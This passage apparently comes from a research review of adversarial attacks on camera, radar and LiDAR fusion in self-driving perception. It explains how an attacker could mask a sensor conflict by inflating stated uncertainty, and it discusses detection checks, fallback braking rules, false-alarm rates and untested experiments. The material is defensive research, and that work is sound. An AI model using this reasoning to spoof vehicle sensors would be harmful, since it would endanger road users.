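If the camera puts an object at 40 metres with an uncertainty of 2, and radar puts it at 20 metres with an uncertainty of 1, the score is 20/(2 + 1), or 6.7. An attacker could hide the conflict by raising the camera's stated uncertainty to 20, which lowers the score to 0.95. But in a system that also weights sensors by certainty, the camera would then lose influence, so an attacker who controls only the camera would have to give up influence to hide the conflict. Raising the radar's uncertainty instead would hide the conflict and give the camera more influence, so combining the score with certainty weighting might protect much less against someone who can affect both sensors.

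To find out which sensor is wrong, Zhou and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement. If the camera data suddenly differ from the prediction and the radar data don't, the camera is more likely to be wrong. A slow attack might avoid this check, since the earlier frames would already contain part of the change. Once the system has identified a suspect sensor, it could reduce that sensor's weight, perhaps only in the affected part of the image, or switch to a separate model that relies mainly on the other sensor. The researchers present these measures as a design framework and have not tested them.

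Switching sensors also has limits for segmentation. Radar may confirm that something solid is ahead, but it returns too few points to outline the pavement as a camera can. The car would then have less information, so it should drive more cautiously.

A reasonable rule is to treat a region as blocked if any sensor credibly detects an obstacle there, even if the fused label is "road". The car can slow down while it collects more frames, then stop or hand over control if the conflict remains. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the distance it then needs to stop from about 16 metres to 6.

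This rule lets an attacker stop the car with false obstacles. Ordinary errors would also trigger it. If each of two sensors reports a false obstacle in one frame in 10,000, a system running at ten frames per second would have a false alarm about every eight minutes. Requiring the obstacle to persist for two more frames would remove many of these, but a car at 50 km/h would travel another 2.8 metres before braking. Braking gently at first also reduces the risk that a false alarm causes a rear-end collision.

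### Which combinations remain untested?

None of these papers tests a segmentation model that combines several sensors, reports uncertainty and faces an attacker who targets both outputs.

| Work | Task | Attack | Uncertainty tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIF | Infrared-visible segmentation | PGD on both sensors, aimed at the labels | No |
| A2RNet | Infrared-visible fusion, then segmentation | PGD on both sensors, aimed at the fused picture | No |
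| Zhou and colleagues | Camera-radar detection and depth | Fixed distortions of one sensor | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Camera-LiDAR detection | Optimised false LiDAR points | No |
| COMMIT | Camera-LiDAR detection | Rotation and shifting of a car | Detection confidence only |
| Invascal | LiDAR segmentation | None | No |

A useful experiment would compare a camera-LiDAR segmentation model with versions that use only one of the sensors. The researchers would attack the camera alone, the LiDAR alone within the limits of a real laser, and both together. They would also compare plain averaging with uncertainty weighting, against an attacker who knows the weighting rule and the disagreement check. They should mainly report how often a pedestrian disappears from the label map without setting off an alarm, along with the number of false alarms on ordinary drives.
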